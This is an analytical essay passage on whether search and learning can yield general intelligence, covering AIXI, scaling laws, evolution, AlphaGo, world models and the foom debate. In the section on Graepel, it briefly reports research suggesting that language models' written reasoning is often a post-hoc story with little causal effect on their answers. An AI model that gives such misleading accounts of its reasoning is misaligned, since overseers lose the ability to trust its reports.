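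AIXI therefore consists entirely of search and optimisation, yet no agent does better on average across the weighted environments. Anyone who accepts the definition has to accept that search and optimisation can, in principle, amount to general intelligence. A sceptic can reply that somebody still had to supply the reward. Legg and Hutter compared this to training an animal, which always wants a treat but may have to solve all sorts of puzzles to get one. The comparison shows that an agent can work out for itself how to earn a reward, but not that it can decide what should count as success.

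### An ideal that nobody can run

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires knowing which programs eventually stop, and no general procedure can determine that. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that a nearly optimal version is "limit-computable": a program could keep revising its choice of action until it settled on the right one, but nobody could generally tell when it had settled. A more practical version, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a fast prediction method and plans using Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the results of such approximations promising.

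Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) connect this theory to current models in *From AGI to ASI*. Legg and Hutter are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent endorsement. They argue that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor. AIXI's other half would correspond to planning, including the search a model does while answering. They conclude that there may be no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking current methods a long way. However, they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains. The theory is therefore little help in estimating how much computation general intelligence would take, which is a central question about the path to it.

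### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems imply that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other, even blind guessing. This seems to rule out general-purpose optimisation.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is either full or empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever a searcher finds in the first box, each of the other two is full in exactly half of the remaining arrangements. So no rule for choosing the next box can do better on average than any other. Newell and Simon had made a similar point in 1976, when they wrote that no system could be more intelligent than any other at a problem whose solutions are scattered at random.

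The usual reply is that the theorems average over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern to find. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of zeros and ones, for instance, has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The real world does have patterns. Objects stay where people put them, and tomorrow's weather resembles today's. The theorems also imply that human brains do no better than guessing when averaged over every possible problem, so the theorems do not distinguish people from machines.

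They do show that a learner with no built-in assumptions is impossible. Legg and Hutter assume that simpler environments deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decision making in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the language can change how agents rank. Advocates of scale can do without this particular weighting, but they need the world to have regularities that their methods can find, and only experience can show whether it does.

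### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed have to add human knowledge to get better results, but over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available for general methods to use.

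*The Bitter Lesson* describes a recurring sequence. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and always helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. AlphaZero fits this sequence well, but Deep Blue fits it only in part because experts built its evaluation function.

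The pattern described in "The Bitter Lesson" is real, but it only compares two ways of doing research. A method can beat every rival at each task so far and still fall short of general intelligence. "Search and learning" is also a broad category that includes many failures, and the essay gives no rule for predicting which general methods will scale. Sutton has since expressed doubt that language models are a path to general intelligence.

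Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more cautious argument in 2016. He called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of people building it this way above 10%, because he knew of no convincing argument against it and learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think. He added that someone in 1990 who had to describe a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given the same group of methods a 10–20% chance.

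Christiano wanted to show that the possibility deserved preparation, and a 10% chance is more than enough for that. His argument is much weaker support for the scale view, since the lack of a good objection does not make something likely, but it helps clarify what the dispute is about. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared a year later. It was a new idea about how to build networks but hardly a new account of what intelligence is, so a prosaic path could include it.

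### What the scaling laws predicted

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI gave the scale view something it had lacked, a quantitative forecast. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error of language models fell smoothly and predictably as model size, data and computation grew. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential revision in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

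L is the loss, the average of −log p for the piece of text that actually comes next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of pieces of text in the training data. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect model. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by the limited amount of data.

| Parameters (N) | Pieces of text (D) | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
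|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.91 |

A loss of 2.58 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is about as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely options. A loss of 1.91 corresponds to about seven options. Each step down the table takes roughly 100 times as much computation and halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.89 to 0.44 to 0.22. Enlarging the model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters while keeping the original 20 billion pieces of text would lower the loss only to 2.39.

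These figures come from one 2022 training recipe, and others who refitted the same data got somewhat different constants. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but mention cases where simple versions fail. Developers have also kept improving the recipes, so later progress did not come from scale alone.

A more serious limitation is that the formula predicts loss, not abilities. Advocates answer that good prediction eventually requires understanding. For example, to predict the figure after "the total of these invoices is", a model has to add up the invoices. In 2007, Legg and Hutter discussed an early test of this idea, proposed by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. He suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a test of how well a program compresses text, which is mathematically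 equivalent to predicting it. The best programs then needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, compared with about 1 for people.

If a piece of text averages four characters, the loss of 1.91 in the table comes to about 0.7 bits per character. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but language models appear to have passed the human mark some time ago. They became far more capable along the way, as advocates of scale expected. Yet few people would say that general intelligence arrived when models passed that mark, so low loss alone was not a sufficient test.

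Some defenders of scale think their forecasts would hold even if language models stopped improving. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay from 2026, estimates the wait for another advance as big as the transformer using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting t more years. The transformer is nine years old, so it has a 9/12, or 75%, chance of lasting three more years, which leaves a 25% chance that a comparable advance replaces it in that time. For an advance as big as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

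This is weak evidence, because the rule uses only a date and someone has to choose which advances to include. The essay also makes a stronger argument, that new paradigms have historically let scaling continue once more computation stopped producing results under an old one. Anyone who makes this argument concedes that existing methods might not be enough.

### The argument from evolution

Evolution is the only process we know has produced general intelligence. It is a blind search that varies organisms and selects them only by whether they reproduce. The most direct reply to premise 3 is that nobody framed problems for this search, yet it produced creatures that frame problems for themselves.

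Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument from evolution. The first is that evolution produced intelligence, so designing it cannot be extremely difficult and engineers will probably manage it. The second is that we could repeat the process by evolving programs on fast enough computers. Both rely on the assumption that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

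Our existence may be no evidence for that assumption. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. If we reason as though we were a random sample of all intelligent observers, a rule known as the self-sampling assumption, both hypotheses predict our observation with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is one.

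A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, gives extra weight to hypotheses under which more observers like us exist. It favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh any contrary evidence we could realistically collect. Many people find this conclusion implausibly strong. Under the same rule, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it does.

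Under self-sampling, the useful evidence comes from developments that were not necessary for us to exist. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. The step from simple nervous systems to clever animals was therefore probably not a fluke. It is less clear how much we can infer about human-level intelligence, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a crow's brain might be like a chess program, impressive at what it does but difficult to extend.

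Timing provides a second clue. Suppose that intelligence requires n improbable steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and people appeared with 1.1 billion left, evolution took 80% of the available time. With seven such steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. With twenty steps, about 1% would. We can therefore be fairly confident that there were not hundreds of such steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of improbable steps, and even a single step could have been almost impossible.

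Rerunning evolution would also take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, and compressing a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the total by 10⁹, which gives 10³⁷ operations a second for a year. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons need to be. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ operations a second. At the rate at which ordinary computers were then improving, a century of progress would multiply that speed by about 10¹⁵, barely reaching the bottom of the range.

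Engineers could avoid much of this computation. Much of evolution's selection was for immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Gradient descent has a further advantage, because it calculates a useful direction for every parameter at each step, whereas natural selection depends on little more than which animals reproduced. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such efficiencies would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and they doubted that the version of the argument based on rerunning evolution succeeds.

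The broader version of this view still has moderate support. Evolution shows that some search can produce general intelligence, given a rich enough environment and enough time. It doesn't show whether gradient descent on text, or any other particular search, can do so with resources people could obtain.

### What would count against this view

Advocates of scale can reconcile almost any result with their view if they count every new idea as more search and learning. To make the view testable, they would have to specify the methods in advance, for instance as pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time search in roughly their present forms. The view would then be doubtful if loss kept falling as predicted but models stopped improving on tasks unlike those in their training.

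The view would also be in doubt if a weakness persisted through large increases in scale and disappeared only when somebody designed a mechanism to remove it. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as practical limitations of today's models, so these are sensible places to look. Sutton's historical claim would be undermined if systems with hand-built knowledge had kept their lead for decades while computation became cheaper. Finally, general intelligence might require about as much computation as evolution used. Search would then be sufficient in principle, but scaling it up would not be a practical path.

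## One missing idea, or many

Some researchers accept that general intelligence will involve search and learning but think current methods lack something essential. Several of them helped invent those methods. They disagree about what is missing and whether it is one idea or many. For them, a narrow program can be important evidence because it may contain a part that general-purpose models still need.

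### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which looked to professionals almost like a wasted turn. Commentators said no person would play there. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that AlphaGo used two networks to guide a tree search, as in AlphaZero. The policy network learned from about 30 million moves by strong players and predicted how likely such a player was to make each move. It gave move 37 about one chance in 10,000. The value network estimated the chance of winning from any position. It learned from the results of 30 million games that an improved policy network played against itself. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo also used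 some quick simulated games.

The search can still choose a move that unlikely, because the bonus it adds to a move's average value grows with the number of simulations. The bonus is c·p·√N/(1 + n), where p is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the total number of simulations, n is the number of visits to the move and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 5, that the most popular moves have an average value of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1, and that an untried move counts as 0. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.005 after 100 simulations, but about 0.16 after 100,000. By then the popular moves' bonuses have shrunk to nearly nothing, so the search tries the unlikely move. If it values the resulting position at 0.4, it keeps returning to that move, which can finish with the most visits.

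### Graepel's missing check

Thore Graepel, a core member of the AlphaGo team, left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026. That autumn he published an essay in *MIT Technology Review* arguing that language models do not reason. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) describes the essay and the dispute that followed.

Graepel thinks move 37 took both intuition and search, though people remember it as a flash of machine intuition. He compares the policy network to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and the search to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The policy network alone would have passed over the move, but the search needed it to narrow the options, since a game of Go has around 250 options at each of about 150 turns, or roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences.

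A language model, in Graepel's view, is a very good System 1 with nothing to check it. Developers have improved results, especially in mathematics and programming, by having models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. But the model produces each step by the same next-word prediction as before. Graepel makes three more specific complaints:

- A model keeps no explicit record of which hypotheses it is considering, how confident it is in each and what remains open.
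- Its knowledge and its way of using that knowledge are tangled together in the same parameters.
- The reasoning it writes down is often a story made up afterwards.

The third complaint has some experimental support. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open-source reasoning models answering mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, though a large share did matter.

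Graepel's remedy is a system that keeps a record of what is established, doubtful, ruled out and still open. Each step of reasoning would change the record, for example by drawing a conclusion, splitting up a problem or choosing an experiment. A separate judge would assess each step by how much uncertainty it removed and accept a new belief only if the evidence supported it.

Information theory offers one way to measure this. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely illnesses, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A test that narrows them down to two removes 1 bit. A test that detects only one of the four removes all the uncertainty a quarter of the time but otherwise leaves three candidates, so it removes about 0.8 bits on average. The judge would therefore prefer the first test. But in this example the four illnesses are already listed. Graepel would have a language model suggest the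 possibilities, so his design still depends on one for much of the framing, which sceptics consider the hard part.

Graepel has founded a company, Metis Reasoning, to build the system. He described the approach to Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, as "a generalisation of AlphaGo". The company's white paper, quoted in *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026), refers to problems that "no amount of scaling can solve". In October 2026 Metis had a working prototype but had published no independent benchmarks.

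### Do people pass the test?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all three complaints apply equally to people. For instance, nobody can directly inspect a person's beliefs, and people often invent their reasons afterwards. Duvenaud asked whether he counted as able to reason.

Graepel answered that Duvenaud could not reason well unaided, but would do much better with pencil and paper, and would be an excellent reasoner if he also followed the scientific method strictly. Duvenaud said that language models with similar tools ought to count as reasoning too, and asked whether that was what Graepel planned to build.

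It is close to what he is planning. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the essay suggests, and is mainly about whether engineers have to design the extra structure or models can acquire it through training and ordinary tools. Another critic blamed current reinforcement learning methods and expected better ones to fix the problem. Graepel asked him whether language models were reliable where nobody could verify their answers, whether they had produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether he would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that the models had not yet reached that level.

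Graepel's argument is more convincing about trust than about capability. He told Butcher that more scaling would "never give you an auditable reasoning trace". That may be a good reason not to let a language model make medical decisions alone, but a system can be generally intelligent without being auditable, just as people can.

His reading of move 37 also needs a qualification. As Dean explains, the figure of one in 10,000 was a forecast of what strong players would do, not a measure of how good the move was. Much of AlphaGo's evaluation of the move came from the value network, which was also a trained pattern recogniser, so AlphaGo was partly checking one pattern recogniser against another. Go also provided exact rules, which let the program work out where each move would lead, and a clear winner at the end of each training game.

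Even so, AlphaGo is strong evidence for Graepel's view, because we can compare its parts with the whole. Pachi, an older Go program, used tree search without deep learning and rarely beat the strongest amateurs. AlphaGo's policy network, playing without search, won 11% of its games against Pachi after learning from human moves and 85% after further training by self-play. Networks and search together beat Lee Sedol. We would not expect so large a gap if either part were enough alone. AlphaGo gives those who think general intelligence needs both learned intuition and search an example of the two working together, though a sceptic who sees it as one more solved game will learn little from it.

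This is evidence about one component of general intelligence, and it doesn't tell us how close we are to having all of them. It also leaves open whether a system has to search while it is being used, or whether it is enough to use search to produce its training data. The chess network BT4, for example, plays at grandmaster level without search, after training on games in which search chose the moves.

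### Learning the rules of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, praised Graepel's essay and said that real reasoning has to involve search. But a search needs a way to predict the result of each action. In Go, the rules determine the result of each move, but the real world doesn't come with such a set of rules. LeCun therefore thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, a system that learns to predict the consequences of actions.

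蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and uses it to try out actions in advance. LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out a design along these lines. The system proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, and another component scores how undesirable they are. The system adjusts the plan until the score stops improving, carries out the first action, observes what happens and plans again.

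No model can predict how each leaf in a video of a tree will move, and such details rarely matter. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore compresses each scene into a summary and predicts the summary of the next scene. However, a network can make perfect predictions by giving every scene the same summary, so training needs an extra mechanism that keeps the summaries informative.

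One early result came from Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist. In 2025 Meta's researchers trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. They used the model's predictions to plan the movements of robot arms in two laboratories, and the arms picked up and moved objects without any training data from those laboratories. The tasks were simple, but the same combination of a learned model and a search had worked outside a game.

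LeCun thinks bigger language models will not close the gap because text is unusually easy to predict. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul that word prediction works well for programming and mathematics, but that most information about the world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself anywhere and in all conditions. The teenager also has more than 15 years' experience of how objects move, which supports his point because he thinks machines need something equivalent.

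Another of his arguments has held up badly. If each word a model writes has a chance e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 words and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 words. The formula assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice errors and go back, and they have produced correct proofs far longer than the formula seems to allow.

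Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta, has $1.03 billion in funding. Mitchell, who is also sceptical about narrow progress, doubts that the goal is clear enough. According to 蒋, she thinks "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

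### Programs and symbols

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, thinks a missing ingredient is the ability to put together a new program for each new problem. Under his definition, a skill that a developer produces by training a system on enormous amounts of data is not a sign of intelligence. He distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One is comparing things by overall similarity, which neural networks do well. The other is finding an exact structure that two things share, as when a programmer sees that two procedures are the same except for one variable.

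Finding exact structures requires search, and the number of candidates grows quickly. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible six-step programs. If a neural network can narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 5⁶, or 15,625, remain. AlphaGo combined a neural network with search in the same way, and Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach for programs. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13% of a set of Chollet's puzzles by program search without a neural network. Their search did better when combined with a neural system, but large general-purpose models have scored far higher.

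*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits Chollet's complaint that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". In mid-2024, he argued that language models were drawing attention away from other research and making it less open. That December, OpenAI's o3 model did so well on his puzzles that he called it a genuine breakthrough. He guessed that it searched among chains of thought much as AlphaZero searches among moves. OpenAI researchers described their reasoning models as language models trained with reinforcement learning. If that description is complete, training produced some of the search that Chollet had expected engineers to build.

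Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need to be combined with symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules. His classic example is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. After examples such as 0010 → 0010 and 1010 → 1010, most people would copy 1111 as 1111. The simple networks of the time gave 1110. They learned each digit position separately, and the last digit was never 1 in training, so they didn't learn the general rule "output x, whatever x is".

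Modern language models copy unfamiliar text without difficulty, partly because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position. Marcus's broader proposal is to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, as DeepMind's AlphaGeometry did in 2024. A language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, a rule-based engine worked out what followed, and together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. In 2025, however, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while writing their proofs in ordinary language. For that task at least, a separate engine wasn't needed. But models now often write and run programs, which are symbolic tools, and Marcus counts this as support for his view.

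Marcus also doubts that good answers show general intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but people became less confident when evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to stay confident. This is a good reason to test models under uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence that they need symbols, since better training might also correct overconfidence.

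### Learning while acting

Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson is popular with people who want to scale up language models, but Sutton thinks these models depend too heavily on human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, while animals learn from the consequences of their actions. A model that only predicts text has no goal in the world, so it can't learn from what happens there whether it did the right thing.

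Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, described an alternative that year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Their agents would learn continuously over months or years, using rewards based on measurable effects. For example, an agent helping someone get fit might use the person's heart rate and sleep.

One obstacle is that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieved. Regularly resetting a few of the least useful units largely prevented the decline. Both findings fit the view that continual learning needs a new mechanism as well as more computation.

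Sutton is less convincing when he treats imitation as the wrong place to start. AlphaGo's policy network began by imitating people, and self-play then made it much stronger. Developers now train language models in the same order, with reinforcement learning after pretraining. His complaint still applies after training, because a typical model's parameters stop changing once people begin to use it.

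Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer of reinforcement learning "superlearners". Investors value it at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Like Metis, the company is betting that the methods behind game-playing programs were the right ones to extend.

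Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the brain is the best guide to artificial general intelligence. He argues that the cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that starts almost from scratch, while older regions such as the hypothalamus supply the drives that steer it. Eight billion people share roughly the same brain design, and any of them who wants to can start learning industrial design. Pretraining, by contrast, turns what a language model reads directly into what it writes. A person who hears an odd sentence doesn't automatically start repeating it, and may ask what the speaker meant. Byrnes expects this dependence on imitation to limit language models however large they become.

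He does not find this reassuring, and he studies how to make brain-like AI safe instead of trying to build it. In 2025 he guessed that once such an algorithm did anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to surpass people at nearly everything. That seems too low. Evolution built the brain through changes that were mostly useful one at a time, which suggests that partial versions of its algorithm would be useful too. Engineers would probably combine these with language models long before they had the whole algorithm. But people copying a finished design could happen to add the crucial part last, so this argument isn't decisive.

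### Many parts

Some researchers doubt that any single idea is missing. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that general capability could come from a large collection of specialised services. Each would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or checking a design, and some would develop new services. The collection could then learn to do almost anything, although no single system had general intelligence or goals of its own. The economist Robin Hanson also expects progress to come from many separate tools.

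On Drexler's view, a narrow success is a small but real step because it adds a working part, even if the chess program itself never becomes more general. The history since 2019 only partly fits this view. Single general-purpose models took over translation, summarising and many other jobs he might have given to separate services. But developers now connect those models to search engines, programming tools and teams of other models, and much of what the resulting products can do depends on the combination.

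The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe another version in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They picture the history of computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. The early rungs are special-purpose machines and programmable computers, and the later ones are machine learning, deep learning, pretrained models and models that follow instructions.

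Suppose a company wants to sort customer complaints by subject. With ordinary programming, somebody writes rules for every subject. With early machine learning, people label thousands of complaints and decide which features of the text matter. Deep learning removes the need to choose features. A pretrained model needs far fewer labelled examples, and a model that follows instructions may need only a sentence describing the job.

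The ladder measures progress by how much people still have to supply, which is what the sceptics ask about. A method moves up by removing most of the human preparation, not by sorting complaints a little more accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody knows how many rungs remain, and that people have generally been bad at foreseeing the next one. The ladder therefore gives reason to expect further advances in generality, but doesn't indicate when they will come.

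### How long would a new idea take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI is far off because language models need a new method. He judges the idea LeCun thinks is missing to be about as big as the transformer, since LeCun still relies on deep learning, and Marcus's to be about as big as deep learning itself. He then applies Lindy's law, which estimates how much longer something will last from its current age. The table extends his calculation to longer waits and adds two other landmarks from his list.

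| Most recent comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

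Alexander concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is necessary should not assume a long wait. One objection is that later ideas may be harder to find, but he replies that the number of researchers has also grown very fast. Another is that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he says much of that time went on building computing capacity that now exists.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the life of the current paradigm. If every fraction of that life is equally likely to have passed, there is a 25% chance that at least three quarters of it has. In that case, after nine years, three years or less would remain. But the transformer's row of the table also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years.

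Alexander's own list shows that the rule is not much help in choosing between a short wait and a long one, because it easily accommodates both. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 21% chance that the next advance was at least 34 years away, and by his dates deep learning arrived 34 years later. In 2016, six years after deep learning, it would have given a 14% chance of a comparable advance within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017.

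The calculation also counts any advance of the right size, whether or not it is the one general intelligence requires. If only half of such advances would supply the missing ingredient, the chance within three years falls from 25% to about 12%. If two ingredients are missing and each independently has a 25% chance, the chance of getting both is about 6%. With five, the chance of getting them all is about 0.1%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because one discovery often makes the next easier and AI systems can help with the research. Still, all else being equal, the wait should be longer if many ideas are missing than if only one is.

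Alexander is right that needing a new idea does not by itself make AGI distant, though his numbers add little to that point. More importantly, well-funded companies are already trying several of the proposed ideas, so their results should be better evidence of how far away AGI is than the age of the transformer.

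## A test case: what AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random play and learned only from games against itself (DeepMind, 2017). It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Within days, two people who had been debating the future of AI since 2008 were arguing about what the result meant.

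### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero had essentially the same kind of network, search and training formula as its successor, AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with three parts, which run at the same time on different machines:

1. **Self-play.** The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations before each move. In the first 30 moves of a game, the program chooses randomly in proportion to the search's visits. After that it plays the most visited move. Random noise in the network's probabilities makes the search try some moves it would otherwise ignore.
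2. **Training.** Using positions from the latest 500,000 games, gradient descent adjusts the network to match the games' results and the search's choices, which are usually better than its own.
3. **Testing.** After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces the old network and generates the next games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the search visits them 800, 600 and 200 times, which are shares of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The training penalty for the mismatch, −π·log p, is 1.20, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.97 if the network learned to output those shares. In a similar position, the search would then start with the first move as the favourite and could spend more of its 1,600 simulations on what comes after it.

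The researchers trained a large version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, then compared it with its predecessors using Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating | Searches during play | Learned from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 | Yes | Yes |
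| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion) | 3,144 | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | No | No |

Search during play therefore added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though nobody could check such a figure. Yet the network alone, which had gained most of its skill from earlier searches during training, was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, giving it about a 37% chance of winning each game.

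The table also helps show how much human knowledge mattered. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some handcrafted features. Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was 327 points stronger than Master. This suggests that most of the improvement came from better methods, and much less from discarding what people knew, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 points, and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more.

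### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated "foom", the idea that a single AI project could suddenly become more capable than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought this could happen. Hanson expected AI to advance through many specialised components from many companies, and thought accumulated knowledge mattered more than "architecture", the basic design of a system.

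In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero as "an element of evidence" for his side. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any earlier program without using the Go knowledge people had built up and passed down over centuries. DeepMind had also built this fairly simple system alone, without buying specialised parts from other firms. In about two years, Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far better than any human.

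Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. On this view, the real world may contain many facts that are hard to learn even for a very fast thinker, and that people have collected over centuries. He wanted anyone who relied on this assumption to write it down and watch for evidence against it. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but argued that if progress were going to be slow and specialised even after machines acquired whatever makes people general, it should not already look so fast without it.

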